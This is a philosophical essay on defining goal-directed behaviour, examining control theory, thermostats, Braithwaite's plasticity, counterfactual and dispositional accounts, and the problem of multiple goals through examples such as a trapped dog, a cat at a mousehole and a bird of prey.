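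A representation of the goal-object cannot be the whole mechanism. In the 1943 account, the goal-object both determined what the behaviour was aimed at and provided feedback about the remaining distance to the goal. A representation can determine the aim, but it cannot provide this feedback because it stays the same however well or badly the search is going. The feedback still has to come from the senses.

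Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, distinguished a control system's sensory signal, which depends on its surroundings, from its reference signal, which specifies the value the sensory signal should have. The system subtracts one from the other, and the difference drives its action. In an artificial system, a person outside sets the reference signal. In an organism, internal processes set it, and Powers wrote, "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." An observer can only infer this signal from the state in which the organism tries to keep its inputs.

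He thought psychologists had missed this partly because of a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, in which an arrow labelled "input" enters the device that computes the error. Engineers knew this arrow represented the reference, which a human operator would set. Psychologists took it for a sensory stimulus, so they saw behaviour as a response to something outside the organism and lost sight of its purpose.

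Powers illustrated the point with a standard laboratory task in which a person uses a control to keep a moving cursor next to a mark on a screen. The experimenter calls any gap between the two an error. But the person could just as easily keep the cursor a fixed distance to one side, and to that person the gap would not be an error. A helmsman may likewise steer by a compass reading a few degrees off the intended course because he remembers that the compass is inaccurate. Subjects usually keep the cursor on the mark only because the instructions tell them to. So the goal-object does not by itself determine the goal, even when it is in plain view.

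A simplified version of Powers's equations shows how such a system behaves when the object is missing. Imagine a light-seeking machine that pulls itself towards a lamp against a spring, so that it gets closer, and receives more light, the harder it pulls. Let *s* be the brightness it senses, *r* its reference, *G* the strength of its reaction to error, *a* its pull, and *d* any change in brightness from other sources. Measuring the pull by the brightness it adds, we have

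*a = G(r − s)* and *s = a + d*

and when the machine has settled,

*s = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)*.

With *r* = 20 and *G* = 49, the results are:

| Situation | Brightness sensed | Remaining error | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, no disturbance | 19.6 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| Lamp, stray light adds 5 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Lamp, smoke removes 5 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| No lamp, complete darkness | 0 | 20 | 980 |

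In the first three rows, the machine changes its pull so that disturbances of 5 units alter the brightness by only 0.1. In the last row, it pulls as hard as its motor allows. It receives no signal from outside, but its sensor still reads zero, which differs from 20. Both the reading and the 20 it is compared with are inside the machine, so the machine can try to reach a lamp even when there is none.

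But the last row is also a problem for definitions that require feedback. Powers defined the feedback path as the physical connection from a system's output back to its input, and counted it as missing when the output makes no difference to the input. In the dark room, pulling makes no difference to the brightness, so the machine has no feedback, even though it has a reference and an error and acts on the error. The repair therefore preserves the machine's goal only by dropping feedback from the definition.

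A defender of the definition can look for smaller feedback loops. Somebody hunting for a pin sees which part of the carpet they have already covered and moves on to the next, which involves feedback whether or not there is a pin. But such loops steer the hand and the eye, and would be the same in a hunt for a button. The defender can also say that pulling *would* brighten the machine's surroundings if there were a lamp, but this makes the definition depend on circumstances that may never arise.

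Powers insisted that control systems control what they sense, and Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, later defended the same view of organisms as collections of feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. If somebody holds a candle under a thermostat, the furnace stays off while the room gets cold. The thermostat is keeping its input where it should be, but its owner would say it had failed. Some will find this consequence of the theory uncomfortable, and it matters more for people, because someone hunting for a pin does not want merely to see something that looks like one. Powers could reply that an organism's inputs include every consequence of its actions that could matter to it. The hunter will pick the thing up and try its point, and a picture of a pin will fail that test. This reply covers any deception that further checking would expose. The only exception is a perfect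 illusion, which few people would accept in place of the pin if they knew about it beforehand.

### Whether a thermostat represents anything

Adams's example of an inner representation was the dial of a thermostat. In a common design, a metal strip bends as the air cools and eventually closes a switch that starts the furnace. Turning the dial moves the switch, which changes how far the strip must bend to close it and therefore the temperature at which the furnace comes on. If the fuel runs out and the room stays at 12 degrees, the dial still points to 20, and on Adams's view this makes 20 degrees the goal even though the behaviour never brings it about.

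Andrew Woodfield held in 1976 that talk of representation in such cases is a metaphor taken from minds. Tugby gives a reason to agree with him. Pursuing a goal whose object is missing requires representing something that does not exist, and the ability to do this is a typical mark of intentionality, a thought's property of being about something. Franz Brentano thought intentionality distinguishes the mental from the physical. If he was right, a device without a mind has no representations in the required sense.

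A thermostat's dial can have its effect without an interpreter, but that does not show that the dial represents a temperature. If the numbers are painted over, nobody can read the dial, yet the furnace still comes on at 20 degrees. A doorstop also determines where a door comes to rest without an interpreter, and nobody thinks that it represents that position.

Wajnerman Paz takes up Garson's comparison of two thermostats. One converts its sensor's readings into symbols, stores them in a small computer's memory, and runs a program with an instruction to turn on the burner if the stored number is below 20. In the other, a metal strip is connected directly to a fuel valve, which opens as the strip bends. The computer's data are distinct from the procedures that operate on them, but the second thermostat has no such distinction, because the bend of the strip both carries information about the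 temperature and moves the valve. Differential equations relating the room's temperature to the valve's position explain everything the second thermostat does. Wajnerman Paz concludes that a system can be goal-directed through negative feedback without representing its goal, or anything else.

The example concerns the representation of the present temperature, but it also applies to the target. The program contains a number, 20, that its instructions use. In the mechanical thermostat, with its strip and valve, the target is only the position at which the valve shuts. If a goal requires a representation in any demanding sense, only the computerized thermostat has a goal, although both may keep a room equally warm. If the valve position is enough, both have goals, but calling that position a representation adds nothing to calling it a setting.

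A defender would probably do best to drop the claim about thermostats. A thermostat has no goal-object, so the missing-object difficulty never applied to it, and it needs only a setting. People looking for planets need something that specifies an absent object, and they plainly have thoughts. The drawback is that having a goal would then consist in different things in different cases, whereas Sommerhoff and Nagel wanted one account for all of them.

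A torpedo that homes on engine noise can search an empty sea, where its goal-object is missing, even though it does not think. Its circuits can specify a kind of sound, so we can say that it is looking for a source of that sound. We cannot say that it is looking for an enemy ship, because nothing in the torpedo distinguishes an enemy ship from a decoy that makes the same noise. A machine's settings can therefore account for some searches for absent things, provided that we describe the goal no more precisely than its sensors allow.

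Tugby considers a bolder reply, based on George Molnar's theory (2003) that physical powers have the marks of intentionality. On this theory, a fragile glass has a power directed at breaking, even if it never breaks. Tugby finds the proposal interesting but thinks it faces serious problems. It also gives little help here, because if every fragile glass is directed at something, directedness cannot be what distinguishes a thermostat from a glass.

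### Explaining representation without goals

A reductive definition cannot simply mention representations, even for creatures that certainly have them. A mark on a map may show where somebody is going, where they have been, or where they must not go. Calling the first of these a representation *of a goal* uses the word that the definition is supposed to explain. Douglas Ehring argued in 1984 that the inner-representation strategy leads to circularity.

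A representation counts as one of a goal if the difference between what it represents and what the system senses drives behaviour that tends to reduce that difference. A record of where somebody has been does not drive behaviour in this way. This definition does not use the words "goal" or "purpose", but it does use "represents", and Tugby doubts that one can explain intentionality without bringing purposes back in.

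An inner state does not always represent what it tends to bring about. An alchemist's idea of the philosopher's stone represents the stone but has never brought one about. Defining representation by what a state tends to bring about works for the dial, which tends to bring about a temperature of 20 degrees, but fails for goals whose object does not exist, which are the cases representation was introduced to handle.

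A more promising answer comes from classical teleosemantics, a family of theories about how mental states come to represent things. Barandiaran and Rama explain in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that these theories rest on functions, and that they define a trait's function by the effects the trait had during natural selection. Suppose that a state of a cat's brain spread because it led earlier cats to mice. It can then represent a mouse even when the hole is empty, just as a stopped heart can still have the function of pumping. This account is not circular, because functions are defined here without reference to goals, and natural selection does not foresee anything.

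This is the strongest reply to the charge of circularity, and it works well for the cat. Vulcan is harder, since no ancestor ever benefited from finding a planet inside Mercury's orbit. A defender would have to build the idea of Vulcan out of simpler ideas, such as "planet" and "inside", that do apply to real things. The thermostat did not evolve by natural selection, and an appeal to its designer's intentions would bring in a purpose. The reply is also unavailable to anyone who, like Nagel and Tugby, holds that a part has a function because it contributes to a goal of the whole system. Their explanation would be circular, because goals would depend on representations, representations on functions, and functions on goals.

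### Identifying feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, pointed out that Taylor and Scheffler had mainly attacked the behaviourist assumptions of the 1943 paper and its use of the word "teleological". Both they and their opponents accepted the concept of feedback itself more or less intuitively and assumed they could recognize feedback.

Intuition is of limited help in deciding whether a system contains feedback, even when the system is a cup of tea. Suppose the tea is 8 degrees warmer than the room and loses half of the difference every ten minutes. The difference goes from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1, like the errors of a machine that corrects half of its remaining distance at each step. The same equation describes both, so we cannot use it to determine which of them contains feedback. Taylor's formula of opposition to whatever an object is doing does not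 distinguish them either, because the tea's cooling reduces the temperature difference that drives it, which slows the cooling.

Habituation, in which an animal gradually stops responding to a repeated harmless stimulus, is a less trivial case from biology. In some species it happens because the sensory neurons, after repeated firing, become worse at exciting the neurons that move the muscles. Wajnerman Paz counts this as negative feedback, and by Taylor's formula it is. But Rosenblueth and colleagues required negative feedback to involve an error relative to a goal, and it is hard to see what error the neurons are correcting, since they have no set level of response from which they have departed. If feedback is what makes behaviour goal-directed, whether habituation has a goal depends on which definition of feedback is used.

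Engineers can distinguish feedback more sharply by asking where the energy comes from. A thermostat's strip needs very little energy to open a valve, and the fuel it releases supplies far more. One could require that in genuine feedback the returning influence controls energy that it does not provide. The tea then fails the test, because the temperature difference itself drives the heat out. Taylor's torpedo on its taut wire also fails, even with its own motor, because the wire corrects the course by pulling. The hormones that regulate feeding pass, as do the small movements a soaring bird uses to steer by the wind. However, to apply this test, an observer has to find out how energy flows through the parts of the system, which is the functional kind of inquiry that the 1943 paper had set aside.

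## Plasticity and the goal that is never reached

The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite defined goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that reaches the same outcome under a variety of circumstances, a property he called plasticity. His definition requires neither feedback nor any knowledge of internal parts. He presented it in *Teleological Explanation* (1947), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, and developed it in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953).

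He set aside deliberate human action, which he thought prior intentions explain. He meant plasticity to cover other cases, such as animal behaviour, where we speak of goals but cannot point to an intention.

### Braithwaite's definition

The definition uses six terms:

- The **system** is the animal, organ or machine whose behaviour is in question.
- The **initial event**, *e*, is the state from which the system starts.
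- The **field conditions**, *f*, are all the surrounding circumstances that affect what the system does during the period.
- The **causal chain**, *c*, is the series of events in the system that follows. Braithwaite assumed that *e* and *f* together fix *c*, so the same start in the same circumstances always gives the same chain.
- **Γ** (gamma) is a type of event, such as eating. A chain attains Γ if it ends in an event of that type and contains no earlier one.
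- The **variancy** is the collection of all those sets of field conditions under which the system, starting from *e*, attains Γ.

A system is plastic with respect to Γ if the variancy has more than one member. Its behaviour is directed at Γ if the system is plastic in this way and the causal chain actually ends in Γ.

None of the six terms depends on a notion of purpose. Nothing in the definition acts backwards in time either, because Γ is the last event in a chain of ordinary causes. On Braithwaite's account, to say that a rat turned left in order to reach food is to say that the turn belongs to a chain that would have led to food in any of the circumstances likely to arise. The explanation works by giving us grounds to expect the outcome.

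Later writers usually separate plasticity from persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a persistent system as one that compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Braithwaite's definition already covers much of this. His field conditions extend over the whole period, so blocking a passage while the rat is running through it produces a different set of field conditions from leaving it open.

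### A rat in a maze

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, defends a definition based on Braithwaite's and illustrates it with a rat in a maze that has food at the centre. The rat gets to the food from any entrance, finds a way round blocked passages and climbs over hurdles. Suppose that a hungry rat starts at one entrance, from which three passages lead to the food: A is the shortest, B is longer and C is the longest. If Γ is eating the food, the variancy includes some field conditions and excludes others:

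| Field conditions | What the rat does | In the variancy? |
|---|---|---|
| All passages open | takes A | yes |
| A blocked | takes B | yes |
| A and B blocked | takes C | yes |
| A blocked while the rat is in it | turns back and takes B | yes |
| Low hurdle in A | climbs over it | yes |
| All passages blocked | searches without success | no |
| All passages open, food removed | searches without success | no |

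The variancy has at least five members, so the rat is plastic with respect to eating the food.

Now take a second rat that has learnt only to run down A and tries no other passage if A is blocked. Three passages that can each be open or blocked allow eight combinations. The first rat reaches the food in seven of them, and the second in the four where A is open. Because the second rat succeeds in more than one combination, it seems to be plastic too, although it has only one route. Braithwaite's definition can avoid this result because field conditions include only circumstances that affect what the system does. Blocking B or C doesn't affect what the second rat does, so only the state of A counts, and the variancy has a single member.

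Andrew Woodfield raised a more general version of this problem in 1976, arguing that any causal process can be made to look plastic if we describe its beginning or middle in finer detail than its end. Kodaj's example is a defective rat that finds the food from only one starting state. Moving a single molecule creates a second starting state from which the rat finds the food. Kodaj replies that we must describe the outcome and the behaviour leading to it at the same level of detail. If a difference of one molecule is enough to distinguish two starting states, it also distinguishes two outcomes, so the defective rat no longer reaches the same outcome twice.

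This reply stops the trick, but at the molecular level no two meals are alike either, so even the healthy rat would never reach the same outcome twice. Plasticity exists only at a coarser level of description, where we talk about passages and meals. That level is natural for a study of rats, but choosing it causes trouble for the idea, which Tugby attributes to Braithwaite among others, that plasticity comes in degrees. We can call the first rat more plastic than the second because we tested both on the same list of conditions, but there is no obvious list for comparing a rat with a thermostat.

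### How an observer finds out the variancy

Braithwaite described two ways of finding out a system's variancy. The first is to deduce it from causal laws. Suppose a toy car always steers towards the only lamp in an empty room, and its battery lasts for 10 metres. Anyone who knows this can work out, before the car moves, that it will reach a lamp 3 or 9 metres away but not one 12 metres away. However, someone who knows the laws that well can already explain every turn of the wheels, and gains little by adding that the car is trying to reach the lamp.

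The second way is induction from past successes. Nobody can deduce a rat's route from the physiology of its brain, but an observer who has seen hungry rats reach food when one route was blocked, and again when another was, can reasonably expect them to get around a new obstacle. Braithwaite thought explanations by goals are most useful in cases like this, because they let us predict an outcome without knowing the laws that produce it.

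Induction requires past behaviour of the same kind as the present behaviour. If "the same kind" means "also looking for food", Griffin's objection to Bertrand Russell applies here too. Braithwaite has a better answer than Russell had, because his definition mentions the initial state. An experimenter can compare rats that have all gone without food for 20 hours without presupposing what the rats are after.

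The more serious limitation is that induction requires successes to generalise from. Tugby quotes Lowell Nissen, who called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" and complained that they ignore the large amount of behaviour directed at goals that nobody ever reaches.

### The dog at the door

Israel Scheffler, who also pressed the objection about missing goal-objects, gave the example of a dog pawing at a door (in Tugby's version, the dog is trapped in a cave). The dog paws because it wants to get out, but the door never opens. The causal chain consists of pawing, perhaps some whining, and eventually sleep. Since the dog's leaving is not part of that chain, the pawing was not directed at leaving by Braithwaite's definition.

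The definition may even identify the wrong goal. A tired dog will end up asleep whether it is raining or dry, noisy or quiet. If the chain ends in sleep, and would have under many different field conditions, the dog meets both requirements with respect to sleep. Wittgenstein exposed the same sort of mistake in Bertrand Russell's definition with his example of a punch in the stomach.

The goal-object, the door, exists and is right in front of the dog. Only the goal-state is missing. The same is true of Tugby's further example, a homing missile that misses because its target has released decoys, and of the machine from 1943 whose corrections grow until it loses the light it is chasing.

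It is hard to believe that only successful behaviour has a goal. Suppose the dog paws at the door at three o'clock and somebody opens it at five past. The dog would have done exactly the same thing at three if nobody had come. Whether its pawing had a goal would therefore depend on what somebody else did five minutes later, even though there is no backward causation from the opening of the door to the pawing.

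A more promising defence is that pawing has worked before. Dogs often get doors opened this way, and an observer who knows this can include "somebody hears the dog" in the variancy. This accounts for the occasional failure, but not for goals that have never been reached. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compasses, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. These people had no past successes to generalize from, and they would not have succeeded in any circumstances, so the variancy is empty. Yet they were certainly trying to square the circle. Braithwaite could explain their efforts by their intentions, as he did with other deliberate action, but anyone who wants a single definition for people and animals cannot.

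Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the causal chain actually reach the goal Γ. This would leave the requirement that the variancy have more than one member, which is already a claim about what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise. The dog would leave if somebody opened the door, if the wind blew it open, or if the latch broke, so it would count as directed at leaving even if none of these things ever happened. Gerd Sommerhoff had already defined his central concepts counterfactually in 1950, so the change was in keeping with other work of the period. But the revised definition includes too much. A cat waiting for a mouse would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, so it would count as directed at the cream as well.

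### What the dog would do if the door opened

On the simplest counterfactual definition, the dog's pawing is directed at leaving if and only if the dog would leave if the door opened. Opening the door is enough to test this.

Nissen objected that what a creature would do need not match the goal it has now. Tugby imagines a deep freeze outside the cave. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. So the dog would not leave if the door opened, even though it was pawing to get out. Nissen's own examples, from 1981, concern people. A man wants to unlock a door but would give up as soon as he saw how formidable the lock was. Another wants to lift a heavy weight, but he injures easily and would pull a muscle before he got it off the ground.

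Braithwaite's concept of variancy partly answers the case of the cold. A single counterfactual fails if the weather is bad, but a variancy contains many sets of field conditions. The dog would leave on a mild day, and the freezing day falls outside the variancy.

It is difficult to say how large the variancy has to be. Two members are too few, because a dog lying contentedly in the cave would also leave if the place caught fire or if somebody outside were frying sausages, yet it has no goal of leaving now. Requiring the dog to leave under all conditions would be too strict, since even the trapped dog would not do that. A natural compromise is to require a sufficient proportion of cases, as David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) did in defining dispositions such as fragility. The trapped dog would leave on most occasions when the door opened, while the contented dog would leave on few.

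Tugby considers this one of the more promising recent proposals, but notes that critics have found problems with it, including the risk that it becomes trivial. Another problem, for goals, is that proportions depend on the surroundings. If the cave is in the far north and it is winter, the dog would turn back nearly every time. The dog does not know this while it is pawing, and it has the same goal as a dog in a warm country, although the proportions are very different.

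The weight-lifter is an even harder case. Braithwaite's field conditions are circumstances around the system, whereas the weak muscle is part of the system's initial state. We can change the room, the floor and the time of day, and the muscle will still tear. Unless somebody else takes part of the load, no set of field conditions leads from that initial state to a lifted weight, so a better way of counting successful cases will not help.

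### Finks and antidotes

Philosophers later had similar trouble defining dispositions, which are properties such as fragility or solubility that a thing can have without ever showing them. The simple definition says that something has a disposition if and only if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Tugby points out that the counterexamples to this definition closely resemble the earlier counterexamples to counterfactual definitions of goals, and that philosophers had overlooked the parallel.

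C. B. Martin's 1994 example is an electric wire. On the simple definition, a wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it, because the test would remove the property being tested. Philosophers call anything that interferes in this way a fink. In Nissen's case the formidable lock is a fink, because the man loses the goal of unlocking the door when he encounters the lock.

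David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Finks usually work by changing something inside the object, so Lewis considered what would happen if the object kept the relevant internal property for as long as the response takes. The wire would have conducted a current if it had stayed connected to its supply. Under this definition, the dog's pawing would be directed at leaving if the dog has some internal property such that, if the door opened and the dog kept that property for long enough, the two together would cause it to leave.

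This is a considerable improvement, and it does not obviously presuppose a goal. A cruder proviso, that the dog would leave if its goal did not change, would be circular. Lewis's version requires only that some property play the right causal role. We need not call this property a goal or even know what it is, though it is presumably some state of the dog's brain.

Lewis's repair works, however, only if the cold removes that state. The dog may stop wanting to go out once it feels the air. Or it may want to go out just as much but want even more to stay warm, in which case the original state is still there but outweighed. The repair gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second, although in both the dog was pawing for the same reason and stays in the cave.

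Alexander Bird showed in 1998 that dispositions face a corresponding problem. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction. Boron rods inserted into the pile absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction without changing the uranium's own properties. Bird called such things antidotes. Lewis's condition does not exclude antidotes, because the uranium keeps the property that would cause the reaction, yet the reaction does not happen.

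Tugby finds an antidote for goals in Douglas Ehring's 1984 example of a bird of prey that regularly misses its target slightly, so that it wounds its prey but seldom kills it. Tugby suggests that the prey might cast unusual shadows that disorient the bird. Nothing is wrong with the bird itself, and it keeps trying to kill, but it would not kill if prey appeared. A definition in terms of proportions also fails, because the bird would only wound in most of the cases where it attacks, which would suggest that its goal is to wound.

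The parallel with dispositions is helpful, but goals are harder to define than it suggests. With finks and antidotes, the object is capable of the response and something interferes. A person can have a goal without being capable of reaching it. A man straining at a 400-kilogram weight that he could never lift is still trying to lift it, and nothing interferes with his lifting it, since he is not strong enough. By contrast, a glass that no blow could break would not be fragile. Even a perfect definition of dispositions would therefore not cover everyone who has a goal, unless it defined goals as dispositions to *try*, and a reductive definition cannot use the word "try".

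### The clause about obstacles

Woodfield had considered a more direct way for a theory like Braithwaite's to deal with failure, though he was not defending that kind of theory. He suggested that its supporters could say, in Braithwaite's vocabulary, that the behaviour would have ended in Γ if no obstacles had been present in field conditions that otherwise belong to the variancy. He also counted the absence of something essential as an obstacle. The dog's obstacle is the shut door, or the lack of anybody to open it, and the bird of prey's is the shadows.

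The clause seems to match how we would naturally describe failure, but its value depends on what "obstacle" means. Tugby argues that neither of the two obvious explanations of the term works.

One way to repair the definition is to list the obstacles that can keep a system from its goal. For the dog, the list might begin with locked doors, deep snow, bigger dogs and tranquillizer darts, and it would never be complete. An unfinished definition is less useful than an unfinished generalization. Many useful generalizations in science have exceptions that nobody has fully listed. We say that aspirin relieves headaches without listing every condition in which it fails. But the definition was supposed to settle whether a system that fails has a goal, and in any new case we would first have to decide whether what stopped the system belongs on the list.

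The other way is to define an obstacle as anything that prevents Γ, but then the clause is true of everything. A stone on a beach, for example, would have the goal of reaching the top of a cliff. The clause counts missing conditions as obstacles, so one obstacle is the absence of anybody to carry the stone there. If we remove everything that prevents the stone from reaching the top, it reaches the top. In general, the clause would mean only that the behaviour ends in Γ under the conditions in which it ends in Γ.

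If we try to avoid this by saying that an obstacle is something that frustrates the system's *goal*, the definition becomes circular. It is still circular, though less obviously, if the clause refers to "ideal" conditions. Tugby observes that we cannot tell whether mild weather is ideal for the dog until we know whether the dog is trying to leave or to keep warm.

The definition could instead refer to "ordinary" conditions, so that the dog's goal is whatever its pawing would lead to in the conditions that dogs usually meet. We can find out how common a condition is without knowing anybody's goals, but this version rules out goals that animals usually fail to reach. Most young salmon die before they can return to the stream where they hatched, and a predator may fail in most of its attacks, yet returning to the stream and catching prey are still their goals.

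Tugby does not claim this proves that a counterfactual definition is impossible. Kodaj avoids the obstacle clause by defining having a goal G as having a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G, without trying to translate "disposition" into statements about what would happen. This is reasonable. Every definition of fragility so far has counterexamples, but nobody concludes from this that there are no fragile glasses, or that their fragility is anything beyond the way their atoms hold together. Finks and antidotes then present no special difficulty, because a disposition can survive when something blocks its effects. The man with the 400-kilogram weight is still a counterexample, because he has no disposition to lift it.

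Tugby goes further and suggests that goal-directedness may be an irreducible power, directed by its nature at an outcome whether or not that outcome ever occurs. The counterfactuals would then be true because the dog has a goal, rather than being what constitutes the goal. This accounts for the dog in the cave, but it abandons the reductive aim that Braithwaite and most of his successors shared. Tugby also concedes that it is not entirely clear whether a theory of powers can handle impossible goals, such as squaring the circle.

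In *Teleology*, Tugby asks what makes the counterfactuals true if it is not the dog's goal. Without appealing to a goal, a reductionist can answer that the state of the dog's brain and body makes them true, just as a metal strip and a valve make it true that a thermostat would turn on the furnace if the room got colder. But a body makes countless counterfactuals true, including the one about the contented dog and the sausages, so the reductionist still has to say which of them constitute a goal.

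### The cuttlefish and the lottery ticket

In all these cases, something goes wrong or would go wrong, but plasticity and persistence also seem to be missing from some behaviour that goes as it should. Kodaj thinks they are plainly necessary for having a goal, since a rat that gives up at obstacles it could overcome is probably not hungry. Tugby mentions two examples that other philosophers have used to question whether they are necessary, Woodfield's cuttlefish and Ehring's lottery.

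A cuttlefish catches a prawn by turning to face it, moving into range and shooting out two long tentacles. The strike takes a fraction of a second, too fast for the cuttlefish to correct it, so the tentacles miss if the prawn darts aside. The strike is therefore not persistent, but it is plainly for the sake of catching the prawn.

Whether the strike is plastic depends, as with the snake's strike at a frog, on where the behaviour begins. If the initial event is the cuttlefish's sighting of the prawn, the variancy is large, because the animal can turn and aim in many directions. If it is the shooting out of the tentacles, their direction is already fixed, and the only relevant condition that leads to a catch is that the prawn is still there. Braithwaite's definition handles such cases more easily than the feedback definition, because it can start from the sighting and does not require correction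 along the way. So the cuttlefish is an objection mainly to definitions that require persistence as well as plasticity, as Kodaj's does.

The lottery is a harder case for Braithwaite. Suppose a woman buys one ticket in a draw of six numbers from 49 in order to win the jackpot. There are 13,983,816 possible results, and she wins on one of them. If the results are the field conditions, the variancy has one member, so her behaviour is not plastic. Nor is it persistent, because she can do nothing to improve her chances once she has chosen her numbers. Counting the 720 orders in which her six numbers might come out would enlarge the variancy, but only by Woodfield's trick of finer description, since the order does not affect whether she wins.

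A defender of the plasticity criterion might reply that the lottery player's real goal is to have a ticket. Her behaviour is plastic with respect to that goal, because she would go to another shop if the first were closed. But she wants the ticket for the sake of the jackpot, and would not buy one if the organizers cancelled the draw. This is more revealing than her chance of success, and it recalls Perry's stricter requirement of 1917, that purposive behaviour occurs when it leads to a certain result and not otherwise. Perry's requirement does not quite fit her either, because she would still buy a ticket if somebody had secretly rigged the draw against her. Her action depends on whether she *believes* that the ticket could win. Braithwaite can accept this, since he already explained deliberate action by intentions, but then plasticity plays no part in explaining what her goal is.

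## Behaviour that fits several goals

If a definition does not require success, its supporters must identify the goal of the trapped dog's pawing without relying on the result. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. His example was a cat that crouches at a mousehole but would also go to a bowl of cream.

### The mouse and the cream

Braithwaite's original definition copes well with a cat that catches its mouse. The causal chain ends in a catch and contains no cream, so the crouching was directed at the mouse. If nothing comes out of the hole, only the variancy is left, and Scheffler's argument begins there:

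1. On the revised definition, behaviour is directed at an outcome if the animal, starting from its present state, would reach that outcome under more than one set of field conditions.
2. A mouse could come out quickly or slowly, to the left or to the right, and the cat would catch it in many of these cases.
3. Somebody could put a bowl of cream to the left of the cat or to the right, and the cat would drink it.
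4. Therefore the crouching is directed at the cream as well as at the mouse.
5. But the cat is crouching there to catch a mouse, and not to get cream.
6. Therefore the definition assigns goals that the behaviour does not have.

A cat can like cream without crouching to get it, so a defender cannot reject step 5 just because cats like cream. Similarly, a woman at a bus stop is not standing there to collect banknotes, even though she would pick one up if it blew past.

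If Tugby is right about a similar case, a behaviourist cannot say that the observer just doesn't know enough about the cat. Tugby's baby son cried at night while both parents slept, and he might have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle. Most people would say that there was an answer, and that nobody was awake to find it out. Tugby argues that a behaviourist cannot say this, because for a behaviourist the problem concerns what there is to know, as well as how anyone could know it.

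Suppose an observer has a film of the cat's every movement and a complete list of what the cat would do in any circumstances. The film shows an hour of crouching, and the list includes catching mice and drinking cream. If having a goal consists only in what the film and the list contain, the observer knows everything relevant but still cannot say whether the cat is crouching for the mouse or the cream. On the revised definition, the cat has both goals, and no fact makes the mouse, rather than the cream, the one it is crouching for.

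Behaviour may still determine the cat's goal, because the list may contain a difference between the mouse and the cream that the revised definition ignores. If it doesn't, whatever makes the mouse the goal must lie outside behaviour, perhaps in the cat's physiology, where Rosenblueth and colleagues located the purpose of voluntary acts, or in an inner representation of a mouse.

### Stages and side effects

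Success would settle the choice between mouse and cream, but it does not settle every choice between goals. Suppose the cat pounces on the mouse, kills it and eats it. Braithwaite's Γ can be any type of event, so an observer may end the chain at the pounce, the kill or the meal. The cat can reach each of these in many circumstances, and it did reach all three, so its behaviour meets even the original definition with any of them as the goal.

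The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, considered a longer chain of effects. An animal sees a predator and calls. Its companions come to believe that a predator is near, so they hide, which keeps them safe. The goal of the call might be the belief, the hiding or the safety.

Braithwaite's definition gives the cat more than one goal, which is reasonable, since the cat may well pounce in order to kill and kill in order to eat. But the definition leaves out the order of these goals, because nothing in it makes the killing a means to the eating.

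Other outcomes accompany the goal without being means to anything. Every time the cat catches a mouse, it also reduces the number of mice in the house by one. The definition counts this as a goal too, although the owner cares about it and the cat doesn't. Bennett (1993) gives a harder case in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal snaps at flies, and whenever it catches a fly it also catches something small and dark. Occasionally the wind blows a piece of bark past, and the animal snaps at that too. One could say that it is after flies and sometimes makes a mistake, or that it is after small dark things and makes no mistakes.

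### The bird that only wounds

The cat's behaviour fits its real goal and some others, but the behaviour of Ehring's bird of prey seems to fit the wrong goal better than the right one. The bird aims to kill but usually only wounds. Suppose that in 20 attacks it wounds 18 animals and kills two. It attacks from any direction, follows its prey when the prey swerves, and nearly always ends by wounding it, so its behaviour is both plastic and persistent with respect to wounding.

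Tugby compares the bird with an example that David Lewis used in 1997 to criticize definitions of dispositions. A Styrofoam dish is not fragile, but striking it makes a noise that a person nearby, the Hater of Styrofoam, cannot stand, so the Hater tears it apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it is not fragile. Philosophers call this mimicking, and in the same way the bird mimics an animal whose goal is to wound.

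The comparison is good but incomplete. We can handle the case of the dish by requiring that the blow break it without anybody's help, but a similar clause would not work for the bird, because the bird does the wounding itself.

The force of the example depends on what the bird does next. If it chases the wounded animal and keeps striking until the animal dies, a definition applied to the whole hunt gives the right answer. If it loses interest once the prey is bleeding, its behaviour gives us no reason to say that it was trying to kill. The case is harder to judge if the bird strikes again, misses slightly again, and the prey escapes.

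Some philosophers distinguish explicit goals, which an animal represents to itself, from implicit goals, which consist entirely in the causal pattern of its behaviour. The two can differ, so anyone who accepts this distinction can say that the bird has the explicit goal of killing and the implicit goal of wounding. A behavioural definition would then be correct about implicit goals and would not apply to explicit ones.

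This is tidy, but it gives up on a single account of everything that has a goal. It may also concede too much, because wounding may not be a goal of the bird in any sense. An experimenter could find out by correcting the bird's aim, for example by changing the light if unusual shadows mislead it. A bird that controlled its attacks so as to wound would adjust its strike until it was wounding again, much as a thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees, whereas a bird that had merely been missing would start to kill and continue to do so.

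The test works only if the bird can adjust. A bird might have a fixed habit of striking ten centimetres to the left of where it sees its prey. If lenses shifted its view ten centimetres to the right, it would kill every time and never correct itself, whether the habit was a defective way of killing or a rigid way of wounding.

### Changing the circumstances

When two hypotheses about an animal's goal, such as the bird's, predict different behaviour, Bennett recommends looking for behaviour that fits only one of them, or creating conditions that would bring it out. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts an example of Sommerhoff's. A rat that has learnt its way through a maze to a food box will swim there if the maze is flooded, so it was not simply repeating a series of leg movements. To find out whether the rat is after the food or the box, an experimenter can then move the food.

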